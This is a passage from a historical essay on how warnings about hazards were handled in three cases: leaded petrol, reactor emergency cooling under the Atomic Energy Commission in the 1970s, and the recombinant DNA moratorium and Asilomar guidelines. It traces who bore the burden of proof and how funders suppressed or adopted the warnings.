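Making critics prove harm and having the industry pay for the research did more damage together than either would have done alone. If critics must prove harm but the public pays for the research, the delay lasts about as long as the research takes. If the seller pays but may not sell until it has shown the product to be safe, it has every reason to finish quickly. On Midgley's early forecast, each year without proof was worth $36 million to the lead companies, and they decided how many studies to fund, on whom, and for how long. Their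 promise to stop had no deadline, no agreed standard of proof and no outside judge. The forty battery firms would be in a similar position if they owned the only laboratory that could test for fires and promised to slow their chargers as soon as it found one.

Continued sales also made the proof harder to get. In *A Study of the Health Hazards Associated with the Distribution and Use*, Kehoe, Thamann and colleagues (1928) reported that it had become "practically impossible" to find a control group of garage workers who had certainly never handled cars running on leaded petrol, although the fuel had been back on general sale for less than two years. The committee had called for public research, but the paper's introduction records that, as there was no evidence of immediate danger, the work was to continue at the industry's expense under the supervision of the Public Health Service.

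The industry built and equipped Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research, and paid his salary except for one dollar a year from the university, according to Nriagu. Kehoe was the laboratory's director, a professor and Ethyl's medical director at the same time. He boasted to the university's president that the laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead. In 1966 he told the Senate that most research on lead in the general population had come from his laboratory and had been funded by the makers and distributors of lead additives.

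None of this required Kehoe to falsify a result. He argued that lead occurred naturally in the body, that the body could get rid of it, and that it did no harm below a threshold far above the public's exposure. He set the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, the level at which he could detect symptoms. Looking for illness that a physician could see would not reveal that a child was learning slightly more slowly. According to Kovarik, after Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 lead-poisoned children in 1943, the lead industry offered him research money and threatened to sue when he refused it. A second source of funds would have let someone else choose the research questions, though public money would not have guaranteed independence, since a government can also withhold money from research into a technology it promotes, as it did with reactor cooling.

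### A geochemist measures the background

At the 1925 conference, Kehoe reported finding lead in the excretions of men from Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold leaded petrol. Aub said that normal people excreted none, and David Edsall of Harvard, who would soon join the committee of seven, suspected that Kehoe's technique was faulty. Kehoe kept finding lead in everyone he tested, and took this as evidence that lead in the body was natural.

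Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, realised while trying to date the Earth that earlier researchers had mistaken lead contamination for the natural level. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the lead in a meteorite can be used to calculate its age, but only if no other lead gets into the sample. Patterson found lead everywhere, including in his own hair, and had to develop unusually strict methods to keep it out of his samples. In a 1965 paper in the *Archives of Environmental Health*, he estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times as much lead as they would have without industry. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, about a two-thousandth of what city dwellers were breathing.

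Kehoe's rule offered no defence against this evidence. Patterson needed neither patients nor the industry's money, and he had used the preindustrial world as the control group that Kehoe could not find. But his figures showed exposure, not illness. He argued that a hundredfold excess of a known poison, which he called "severe chronic lead insult", must be doing damage that doctors were missing. The strongest direct evidence came in the 1970s, when the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues collected milk teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren. They found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse at school, even after the researchers allowed for social background.

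Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper before publication. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" and recommended printing the paper so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost his research funding, and members of Caltech's board who worked for the oil industry pressed his dean to dismiss him. He kept his post, found other funding, and later showed that recent layers of Arctic ice held far more lead than old ones.

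### Health evidence or catalytic converters?

By the early 1970s, petrol contained more than 270,000 tons of lead a year in the United States and 350,000 tons worldwide, according to Nriagu. Kovarik puts the American figure lower, at about 200,000 tons for 1973. Both American figures are at least four times what Aub had feared.

The phase-out began because of rules on other pollutants and had little to do with lead poisoning. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. General Motors proposed to meet this requirement with catalytic converters, but lead ruins their platinum surfaces. The company had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer earned money from the lead additive, and it now needed unleaded petrol. Cars with converters, and pumps selling unleaded petrol, began to appear around 1975. This would probably have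 happened even if Patterson had never studied lead pollution.

Converters did nothing about the leaded fuel that older cars used, which still made up 40% of American petrol in 1985. Reducing that lead required limits on the average lead content of all the petrol a refinery made, and the case for those limits rested mainly on health. The Environmental Protection Agency announced the first limits in 1973. Ethyl sued, and a panel of judges threw the rules out as arbitrary. In 1976 the full appeals court restored them, holding that the law was precautionary and the agency did not have to prove actual harm before acting. The ruling reversed the burden of proof that Kehoe had set in 1925. Petrol had averaged 2.2 grams of lead a gallon in 1973, and by 1986 the limit was 0.1. The United States banned the remaining leaded petrol for road vehicles on 1 January 1996.

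The best evidence of Patterson's part in this comes from an opponent, Herbert Stokinger, a former chief of toxicology at the Public Health Service and a close friend of Kehoe. Stokinger complained to the journal's editor about the 1965 paper but conceded that it had "furnished the requisite fire" for a large and necessary investigation. Catalytic converters probably explain why unleaded petrol reached the pumps when it did, and the health evidence probably explains why lead disappeared from the rest of the supply before the last old cars left the road. The records do not show more exactly how much each contributed.

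In the mid-1970s the average American child under six had 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, above the 10 that health authorities later treated as poisoning. By 1996 the average was 3.6. Most of Europe banned leaded petrol in 2000, and 25 African countries agreed on a phase-out plan in 2001. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

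## Reactor cooling, 1970 to 1979: safety researchers against the agency that paid them

From the start, research into reactor cooling had the kind of public funding that critics of leaded petrol had asked for. But the money came from the US Atomic Energy Commission, which also encouraged companies to build nuclear plants and licensed those plants. Around 1970, scientists at the laboratories the commission paid to study how plants might fail began to doubt a safety system on which every large new plant depended.

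### What the emergency water is for

A typical reactor of the time held about a hundred tons of uranium in ceramic pellets stacked inside tens of thousands of thin metal tubes called fuel rods. At full power the centre of a pellet reached about 4,000 degrees Fahrenheit. Water flowing between the rods carried the heat away to make electricity and kept the metal of the tubes, called the *cladding*, at about 600 degrees.

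*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a book chapter sympathetic to the Commission's critics, explains what happens if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. The chain reaction stops because it needs the water to slow its neutrons, but the radioactive products that have built up in the fuel keep giving off heat, which nobody can stop. The *emergency core-cooling system* must flood the core with fresh water within about a minute. If it fails, the cladding ruptures and the fuel melts, and within an hour the molten core could get through the six-inch steel vessel around it.

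Engineers had relied on the containment building, a thick concrete shell around the reactor, to hold whatever escaped from the reactor vessel. In the mid-1960s, however, utilities began ordering much larger reactors, which would produce more heat after shutdown. In October 1967 a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported that a molten core might breach the containment too. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history sponsored by the agency that later took over the Commission's regulatory work, recounts that Ergen and a minority of the task force thought many of the report's reassurances about emergency cooling were judgements rather than fact. They considered a dissenting statement, but dropped the idea when the other members agreed to revise the text. The Commission published the report with a press release that gave no hint of the report's contents.

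If containment might fail in the worst accident, the public's protection depended on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested in a working reactor.

### A core nine inches long

In November and December 1970, researchers at the Commission's testing station in Idaho ran four small experiments. They heated a model core electrically, let its cooling water escape through a simulated pipe break, and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break. The contractor that ran the tests reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

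The model was crude. Its core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. It had only one loop of pipe carrying water in and out of the vessel, and the break was in that loop. A power reactor had two to four loops, so emergency water that could not reach the core through one might still reach it through another. The tests therefore did not show that the cooling system in a real plant would fail.

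The tests did show that the engineers' computer programs had failed to predict how the model would behave. Engineers used similar programs to design the real systems and had very little other evidence that those systems would work. One scientist on the project felt fairly sure that the water would flood a real core, but added that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

Emergency water can cool a reactor core only if it can flow between the fuel rods. Industry experiments had suggested that overheated rods would swell by no more than 60%, but researchers at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, found that the swelling might exceed 100%, enough to obstruct the flow. Manufacturers also maintained that the rods' cladding would hold together up to 2,700 degrees, but the Oak Ridge researchers found that it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or after 35 minutes at 1,950.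 Brittle cladding can shatter, and the core may then collapse into a heap that water cannot get through.

### Who decided what to test

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Commission conflicting jobs, according to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010). It had to promote nuclear power and protect the public from the hazards, in addition to making nuclear weapons. To judge whether a plant was safe enough to license, its regulatory staff depended on research that a different branch ordered and paid for, the Division of Reactor Development and Technology under Milton Shaw. Shaw's main project was the breeder, a reactor that would make more fuel than it used. The commissioners and the congressional committee that oversaw them considered the breeder more urgent than testing the type of reactor that utilities were already building.

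Robert Gillette, a reporter for *Science*, found that between 1965 and 1968 the Commission diverted or failed to spend $12 million, or 8.5%, of the money Congress had voted for reactor safety research. Walker describes less deception and more neglect in the following years. White House budget officials wanted savings, and asked why safety research should keep growing when the Commission was already licensing plants as safe. Shaw favoured the breeder reactor when dividing what was left. Spending on the safety of ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971.

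The most important experiment was delayed for years. The Commission was building a small working reactor in Idaho, called LOFT (for "loss of fluid test"), in which researchers would break a pipe on purpose to see whether the emergency water saved the core. In 1967 they expected to start these tests in 1971. By early 1970 the date had slipped to 1974, and the first test with nuclear fuel took place in December 1978. Lack of money was only one reason. The contractor managed the project poorly, the Commission changed its purpose halfway through, and Shaw insisted on strict quality standards that slowed construction.

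Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the Commission's regulators, led a new task force on emergency cooling in the spring of 1971. He learned from one of Shaw's deputies that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho would soon lose their jobs unless more money arrived. To build a better model, the staff had also taken apart the one used in the failed tests, and they had no money to put it back together. Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

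The manufacturers did not want to fill the gap. They thought their designs were safe enough, and that if the Commission had questions, it should pay for the answers. Unlike the lead industry, which had wanted to control the research on its product, the reactor industry mostly wanted less research. The Commission's own panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had been asking for a vigorous programme of tests since 1966. Nobody questioned its members' competence, but five years of confidential persuasion had achieved very little.

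### Four ways to override a warning

The Commission first tried to keep the results quiet, even from Congress, but on 26 May 1971 the *Washington Post* reported the Idaho tests on its front page. More than fifty applications for new plants were under review, and congressional hearings on the slowness of licensing would open on 22 June. The commissioners decided not to wait for Hanauer's task force to finish. On 19 June they announced "interim criteria", rules that a plant's emergency cooling had to meet at once. The main rule was that the cladding must not exceed 2,300 degrees after a pipe break. Operators would calculate this with the same sort of program that had failed to predict the Idaho results, although they now had to assume that the first water injected would be lost.

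Two of the Commission's own regulators had objected to this approach in writing. On 1 June Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that analysed how reactor systems perform, and his deputy Robert Colmar told the task force that the programs could not predict performance reliably enough to be "a clear basis for licensing". The task force recommended the rules anyway. James Schlesinger, who became chairman later that year, was reportedly upset to learn in 1972 that the scientific basis of the rules was in doubt, after his staff had assured him it was sound. As with the Challenger launch, the people who overrode the warning seem not to have passed it on to their superiors.

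*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* documents other methods of disposing of a warning without answering it. In June 1971 the Commission stopped paying for the fuel-rod experiments at Oak Ridge, soon after the troubling results began to appear. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research there, wrote back that "we are astounded at your decision to discontinue this experimental work". The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the results were the reason, because money was short and the Commission was ending other safety projects too.

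Shaw's office also edited reports before release. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the contractor in Idaho, later testified that his staff had to cut nearly all discussion of what the failed tests might mean for real reactors. When a lawyer asked Shaw whether this was censorship, he accepted the word, with reservations, and said that reports should contain facts, not speculation. The editing diluted the warning before the reports were released, because it kept the measurements but removed the inference about what they meant for reactor safety.

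The remaining method was to move researchers to other jobs. In January 1972, as public hearings on the rules were starting, Rosen lost his post and received an advisory one, and Colmar asked for a transfer. Haire moved to a job in "program development" some time after he testified. Officials denied that this was a reprisal, and Rosen said drily that he had to "consider it as a promotion". The president of Haire's company had been more candid, warning that employees whose comments soured relations with its customer, the Commission, might not stay in the same position. A transfer attracts less notice than a dismissal, such as those of three safety researchers at OpenAI in 2026, but it still stops the specialist from working on the subject.

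### An economist, a physicist and a deadline

The people who forced these matters into the open knew almost nothing about reactors when they began. Daniel Ford had earned an economics degree at Harvard in 1970 and was studying the costs of generating electricity. In the spring of 1971 he saw an official notice giving the public thirty days to request a hearing on the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts. He took it to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had formed in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, particularly in weapons. Ford, the physicists Henry Kendall and James MacKenzie, and a nuclear engineer named Ian Forbes took up the case and filed the petition hours before the deadline.

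A citizens' group in Chicago told the Union of Concerned Scientists about the Idaho tests. In July 1971 the Union published a report on emergency cooling systems. It concluded that the systems were "likely to fail" in an accident, and that in unfavourable weather a release of radioactive gas could kill people 75 miles downwind. The report called for a halt to new operating licences until the question was resolved. NBC and CBS carried the story on national television the evening it was published. Henry Kendall, who helped write the report, later admitted that at the time he was unsure of basic differences between the two main types of reactor.

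Walker observes that the report contained no new information, and that some scientists in the national laboratories had similar doubts but did not share its alarm. Cottrell's staff, for instance, wrote that they were "not certain" the interim rules would do their job. The warning therefore became stronger as it spread, which probably helped it reach the evening news but also let the Commission accuse its critics of exaggerating. The publicity came late, since by 1972 utilities already had nuclear plants running, under construction or on order that amounted to about 40% of the country's total generating capacity in 1970.

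The licensing process gave the Union influence. Anyone who joined a hearing in time became a party to it, with the right to question the evidence. The hearing board could withhold a licence, and each month of delay cost a utility millions of dollars. The burden of proof also helped the critics. The law required assurance that a plant was safe, whereas Kehoe's rule had required the critics of lead to show actual harm, so the Union had only to find a gap in the Commission's case. Three people could hope to do that, even though they could never have matched the Commission's knowledge of reactors.

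In December 1971, after Ford had questioned witnesses about another plant, Indian Point 2 near New York City, the board there announced serious doubts about the interim rules. Every other board might now raise the same objection, so the Commission agreed to hold a single national hearing on emergency cooling to avoid repeating the argument at each plant.

### Twenty-eight names

The hearing began in January 1972 and took up 135 days over a year and a half. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants. Four reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and the Commission's regulatory staff were on one side, and sixty citizens' groups, with the Union as their technical arm, were on the other. Commission employees made up the hearing board. The citizens' groups could not compel testimony or the release of documents, but when they threatened to sue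 under the Freedom of Information Act, the Commission released most of the internal memos they wanted. More memos arrived in unmarked envelopes. One of the Commission's lawyers also mistakenly gave Ford a sheet of advice for witnesses that included "Never disagree with established policy."

Norman Lauben had served on the task force that wrote the interim rules. Myron Cherry, the lawyer for the citizens' groups, asked whether any member present could not personally support the official testimony, and Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. He explained that if one variable in the computer programs were 20% lower than assumed, cooling systems that passed the rules might not prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses testified that a 20% error was within the measurement uncertainty.

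This was so damaging because a plant could pass without good evidence that its core would survive. Suppose a program predicts a peak of 2,250 degrees, just under the limit of 2,300. The plant passes, even if a plausible error in a single input would put the answer far above the limit. Hanauer disagreed with Lauben and thought the rules cautious enough. When Cherry asked him which of them understood the matter better, Hanauer replied, "I think Mr. Lauben does."

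Philip Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge metallurgist whose fuel-rod experiments the Commission had cancelled, testified in March. His written testimony was bland, but under questioning he criticised the rules sharply and said that many colleagues in the Commission's laboratories and headquarters shared his concerns. When asked to back this up, he read a list of 28 names into the record. They were people he had worked with or at least talked to more than once, including Cottrell.

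The outsiders had already met some of these people in November 1971, when Ford, Kendall and MacKenzie visited Oak Ridge. They had expected the scientists there to defend the Commission, but the scientists largely agreed with the three visitors. Kendall used the laboratory's data to estimate that about 85% of the fuel rods in a core might swell enough to block most of the coolant flow around them. One of the laboratory's directors reported to Shaw that Kendall had used the data correctly, within the limits of their accuracy.

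Neither the laboratory scientists nor Ford and Kendall could have made the case alone. The scientists had the knowledge, but they worked for contractors that depended on the Commission's money. Ford and Kendall knew less, but Shaw could not transfer them. They learned what to ask from the scientists and their reports, and Cherry and Ford then asked it in public. An engineer who privately agrees with a warning normally has to volunteer that view to count as a supporter, which looks disloyal, whereas a witness under cross-examination only has to answer truthfully. Schlesinger made this easier by asking the director of Oak Ridge to tell his staff to give their views fully. Kendall was modest about his side's role, telling the hearing that the difficulty with the Oak Ridge experts was "that they are not heard", not that they knew too little.

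The list of 28 does not show what share of the specialists had doubts. Rittenhouse was reporting other people's opinions, and the laboratories at Oak Ridge and Idaho each employed several thousand people, most of whom did not work on emergency cooling. Rosen testified that the doubters were probably a majority of the knowledgeable people available to the regulators. If he was right, the doubters were a minority within the industry and the Commission but not among people who had studied the problem.

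Under cross-examination, Shaw insisted that the rules were adequate and that he had written his testimony himself, but when Ford asked which documents he had consulted, he could not recall any. *Nucleonics Week*, a trade paper that did not oppose nuclear power, reported that he had been "verbally floored". Kendall then spent nearly two weeks on the stand in August. A lawyer for Westinghouse, the largest American reactor manufacturer, said he would test Kendall on 24 technical disciplines but stopped after two. By the time *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* appeared, the effort had cost about $200,000. Environmental groups paid much of this, and Kendall and Ford raised a good part themselves, with little help from scientific societies.

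### What the Commission changed

In autumn 1972, while testimony at the national hearing was still under way, the Commission told its local boards to disregard the cooling question and proceed with licensing seventeen new plants. Kendall concluded that the hearing had served mainly to set the issue aside while the plants opened.

The commissioners issued their final rules on 28 December 1973. Most of the manufacturers had asked for weaker rules than the interim ones, and the citizens' groups had argued that no rules could be justified without better experiments. The commissioners essentially adopted their regulatory staff's proposal, which was slightly stricter than the interim version and filled some of its gaps. Kendall had called that proposal largely "cosmetic", while Walker and Wellock describe the revisions as "small but important". The Union had originally demanded a halt to new licences,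 so the final rules were at best a weakened version of what it wanted.

The warning had more effect on research. In May 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist who had become the Commission's chairman that year, moved responsibility for the safety of ordinary reactors from Shaw's division to a new one. Shaw resigned within weeks, at her demand. According to the trade press, researchers in Idaho were "dancing in the streets". *Seventies*, an online history of reactor safety, credits Ray's decision with a huge increase in research on emergency cooling. A senator from Tennessee had proposed the same reorganisation in May 1972, after consulting people at Oak Ridge, but the Commission's leaders had opposed it. The hearing had since exposed how Shaw ran the programme, and this was probably a major reason the reorganisation went ahead, along with the change of chairman.

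It is harder to judge how much the cooling controversy contributed to the break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress divided the agency in two in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to promote reactors, opened in January 1975. *Seventies* treats this as the final result of the controversy, and notes that a respected technical leader in Idaho had resigned in September 1974 with a letter that the *New York Times* printed on its front page. Critics had attacked the agency for years for both promoting and regulating reactors, but the reform passed when it was also useful to people who wanted more reactors. Walker and Wellock point out that President Nixon asked for a separate agency after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, as part of his response to the energy crisis, hoping to license plants faster.

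### What the warners got right and wrong

The results of the experiment that the Commission had long put off went against its critics. *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) summarises the tests, in which researchers broke a large pipe in the Idaho reactor. The emergency water cooled the core effectively, even when they deliberately impaired the system. Only a small part of the water bypassed the core, compared with 90% in the 1970 model, and the cladding stayed well below the temperature limit for licensing. LOFT was still a scale model, with about a sixtieth of the power of a commercial reactor, but it was a far better one than the 1970 model, which had a nine-inch core and a single loop. The Union's claim that emergency cooling was likely to fail now looks wrong, at least for a large pipe break, which was the accident in dispute.

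Yet the same tests supported what Rosen, Colmar and Lauben had said about the computer programs. In most of the tests, the fuel cooled sharply while the original water was still rushing out, before the emergency water could cool it. The programs had not predicted this, and even newer ones calculated it poorly. Their errors turned out to be on the safe side, but nobody could have known that in 1971. The insiders had said that engineers lacked the knowledge to estimate realistically how emergency cooling would perform and how uncertain the estimate was. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Compendium of ECCS research for realistic LOCA analysis*, which reviews the work done since 1974, concludes that engineers can now do both.

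I think the insiders' warning therefore holds up better than the Union's version of it. The insiders had mostly said that the evidence was too weak to support the Commission's confidence, and they were right. The later results do not justify the decision to license reactors without stronger evidence, but they do suggest that a complete halt to licensing would have been very expensive and prevented few or no accidents of this kind. Colmar's suggestion, to run reactors at reduced power until the experiments were done, would have cost less and better matched what was known at the time.

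On 28 March 1979 an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania melted about half of a reactor core. A relief valve stuck open and let the cooling water out, though no large pipe had broken. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the instruments did not show clearly what was happening, and the operators misread the situation and cut the flow to a trickle. The containment held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor escaped. The critics had been right that a severe accident was a real possibility, but the long argument over large pipe breaks had drawn attention away from small failures and human error.

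Bert Dunn, who managed safety analysis at Babcock and Wilcox, had also seen that danger. According to *Seventies*, a very similar accident had happened at another Babcock and Wilcox plant 18 months before Three Mile Island, while the reactor was running at low power. Dunn drafted a memo for the owners of all the company's plants, with instructions to operators that would probably have saved the Three Mile Island reactor, but the memo never reached the people who ran the plants.

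## Gene splicing, 1973 to 1982: the leading scientists warned about their own work

The biologists who learned to splice genes in the early 1970s were worried about their own experiments, so they did not have to get a warning past an employer or a manufacturer. In 1974 some of the best-known people in the field asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments, and they did. Two years later the agency that paid for most of the research turned the advice into rules.

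### Cutting and joining DNA

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often from species that cannot interbreed. To make it, they use restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs. In 1972 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends, short loose strands that pair with those on any other DNA the same enzyme has cut. A biologist can therefore cut open a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA from a bacterium, add a toad gene with matching ends, and let the ring close around it. A bacterium that takes up the ring copies the toad gene whenever it divides.

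The bacterium was usually *E. coli*, which biologists had studied for decades. It also lives in the human gut and exchanges DNA with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Scientists feared that a harmless laboratory strain might pick up a gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or one from a tumour virus, and then escape and spread it.

### From a phone call to a moratorium

Scientists were worried about gene splicing before the method worked. In June 1971, at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, Mertz described an experiment that her supervisor, the biochemist Paul Berg, was planning. He would join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and possibly put the result into *E. coli*. Fredrickson, a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), recounts in his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that her instructor,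 Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* step that autumn. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he did so because he could not rule out a risk to himself and his staff. Berg thus accepted that he had to show his experiment was safe, whereas Kehoe, defending leaded petrol, had expected his critics to prove harm.

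In the summer of 1973 Herbert Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting in New Hampshire, that he and Stanley Cohen had spliced two plasmids together. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour, the remaining scientists decided to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee and to publish their request. The Academy asked Paul Berg to lead the committee.

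Berg and six others met for a day in April 1974. Norton Zinder, one of the six, reportedly remarked that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. In July they did. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that such bacteria did not already have
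- linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid

They also advised caution in splicing other animal DNA into bacteria. They asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee, and they asked scientists to hold an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Eleven people signed the request, at least one of them for reasons beyond worry about safety. Fredrickson cites an account in which Cohen learned that no plasmid specialist had attended the April meeting, feared that the committee would restrict his field but not others, and threatened to write his own letter. Berg then invited him to sign, so the request carried the names of both inventors of the new method.

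The National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as "universally observed". It covered only the two deferred kinds of experiment, and other splicing continued. Some scientists objected. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, thought the letter pompous, partly because a word missing from the version in *Nature* made it seem to ban his long-standing research. But Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama gave up experiments he had already begun, and sent colleagues hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits.

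### Four days at Asilomar

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to the *Chronology of Major Events Associated with Formulation of Policy* (1976), 150 people attended, including four lawyers and 16 journalists. Berg chose the scientists, NIH paid most of the bill, and the journalists agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

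On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted biological containment as a way to resume the work more safely. Biologists would cripple the bacteria and plasmids so that they could not survive outside a laboratory, which would make an escape matter less.

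The panel on animal viruses reported the same day that most experiments could proceed under existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist on the panel, refused to sign and attached a page in which he asked colleagues to wait for safer carriers of the DNA. A day later the panel issued a new report that unanimously recommended both physical and biological containment. Lewis may have persuaded the other members, but they had also heard Brenner's arguments in the meantime.

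On the third evening the lawyers explained negligence and liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might make the final decision on laboratory rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers drafted a statement overnight. In the morning Brenner asked for a vote on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", and nearly everyone agreed. When the whole statement came up at noon, only four or five people opposed it, including Watson, Cohen and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording.

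The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk, with stricter containment at each higher level. It advised against some experiments for the time being, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

### What the guidelines required

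As soon as the conference ended, the new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. It then spent most of 1975 writing permanent ones. Many scientists wrote to criticise the July draft, most of them because they found it too lax. A second group revised it, and in December the committee compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

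They gave every permitted experiment a physical and a biological rating, and researchers had to meet both. P1 meant ordinary good laboratory practice, and P2 added a few precautions, such as avoiding airborne droplets. P3 required a laboratory under negative pressure, so that air flows in and not out. P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving. On the biological scale, EK1 meant using K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 required a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required researchers to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

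NIH and the scientists had now done everything requested in the 1974 letter. Within two years, the warning had reached the fifth step on the scale, adoption in practice, in the laboratories that NIH funded.

### Why did the scientists agree so quickly?

The obvious explanation is the signers' standing. Watson had helped discover the structure of DNA, Boyer and Cohen had made the technique work, and Berg, Baltimore and Daniel Nathans would all win Nobel Prizes by 1980. An earlier episode suggests that it mattered who asked. Lewis worked with hybrid viruses that he thought might be dangerous, and he persuaded NIH to share them only with researchers who signed an agreement about precautions. Fredrickson notes that a number of them broke it. Both cases involved similar scientists and a similar hazard, but Lewis was almost unknown, and his agreement got none of the publicity that Berg's letter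 did. By the end of Asilomar, the consensus no longer depended on particular eminent scientists, since it held even though three of them opposed it.

Control over grants only partly explains the American pause, because in July 1974 NIH had no rules on gene splicing to enforce, and it did not set up its committee until October. Grants had a clearer role in France, where the research agency imposed the moratorium that summer through its reviews of grant applications. American scientists may have guessed that NIH would do the same. Grants probably mattered more after 1976, when following the rules required building expensive rooms. NIH funded the vast majority of the work and could withdraw its support.

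The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH should not regulate the same research it was funding. Much the same conflict had weakened reactor safety at the Atomic Energy Commission. It did less damage at NIH, probably because the researchers had raised the alarm themselves and the advisory committee began holding its discussions in public.

The small size of the request also helped. Scientists had to give up two kinds of experiment for seven months, and a meeting to reconsider was already planned. Those who complied delayed their work without losing their careers, and their rivals were waiting too. But a small request was not enough on its own. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* observes that no moratorium followed the 2023 open letter asking for one on the most advanced AI. The brevity of the pause also cannot explain why scientists accepted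 the 1976 guidelines, which were neither short nor simple.

The field was also small. Curtiss could reach much of it by post, and most of its leaders could fit into one conference centre. These leaders met constantly, so a forbidden experiment would have been hard to publish and therefore hardly worth doing. The field would not have stayed small, because the enzyme EcoRI made splicing easy for newcomers, but the Gordon Conference sent its letter within about a year of Mertz's discovery.

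Little money depended on the work yet. The Asilomar statement records that the technique had no practical application so far, and Fredrickson's list of participants includes only six scientists from companies or their research institutes. The makers of leaded petrol and reactors, by comparison, already had large sums at stake when the public first heard of the dangers. Molecular biologists did compete fiercely for discoveries. In 1971 Watson had approached Lewis after a talk and listed the ways he could force Lewis to hand over his viruses. But a scientist could still make a discovery first after a seven-month delay, while a company would have to keep paying for a factory it had already built.

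Because all these conditions were present at once, this single case cannot show how much each contributed. The timing suggests, however, that prestige, a modest request and the absence of commercial interests produced the pause, while fear of outside control and the power over grants helped turn it into lasting rules.

### Beyond the reach of grants

NIH's power to withdraw grants did not extend to companies that had none. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* credits the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies with using their own powers to make the few private laboratories comply. No single law covered everyone. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, but none passed. NIH staff drafted the first, which would have overridden local rules for a limited time. Some members wanted penalties,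 while others trusted the scientists or preferred to leave the matter to towns and cities.

Industrial researchers applauded the guidelines' safety provisions, according to an account in Fornell (1977), *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*. According to the same account, drug makers were interested in *Streptomyces*, the bacteria that produce most antibiotics, but the guidelines required P4 facilities for experiments with these bacteria, and none were available. Commercial pressure on the guidelines was beginning just as Congress was failing to give them the force of law.

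Some local governments acted on their own authority. On the evening NIH announced the guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a hearing on gene splicing at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A citizens' board met twice a week that autumn, knowing that the city might ban the research if there was no agreement on rules. The ordinance of February 1977 went beyond the federal guidelines by requiring local inspections. The essay *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues from this that the scientists' self-policing was only a small part of what happened. That seems a fair description of how the public came to accept the research, but the scientists were responsible for the earlier pause and the first containment rules.

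### The rules relax

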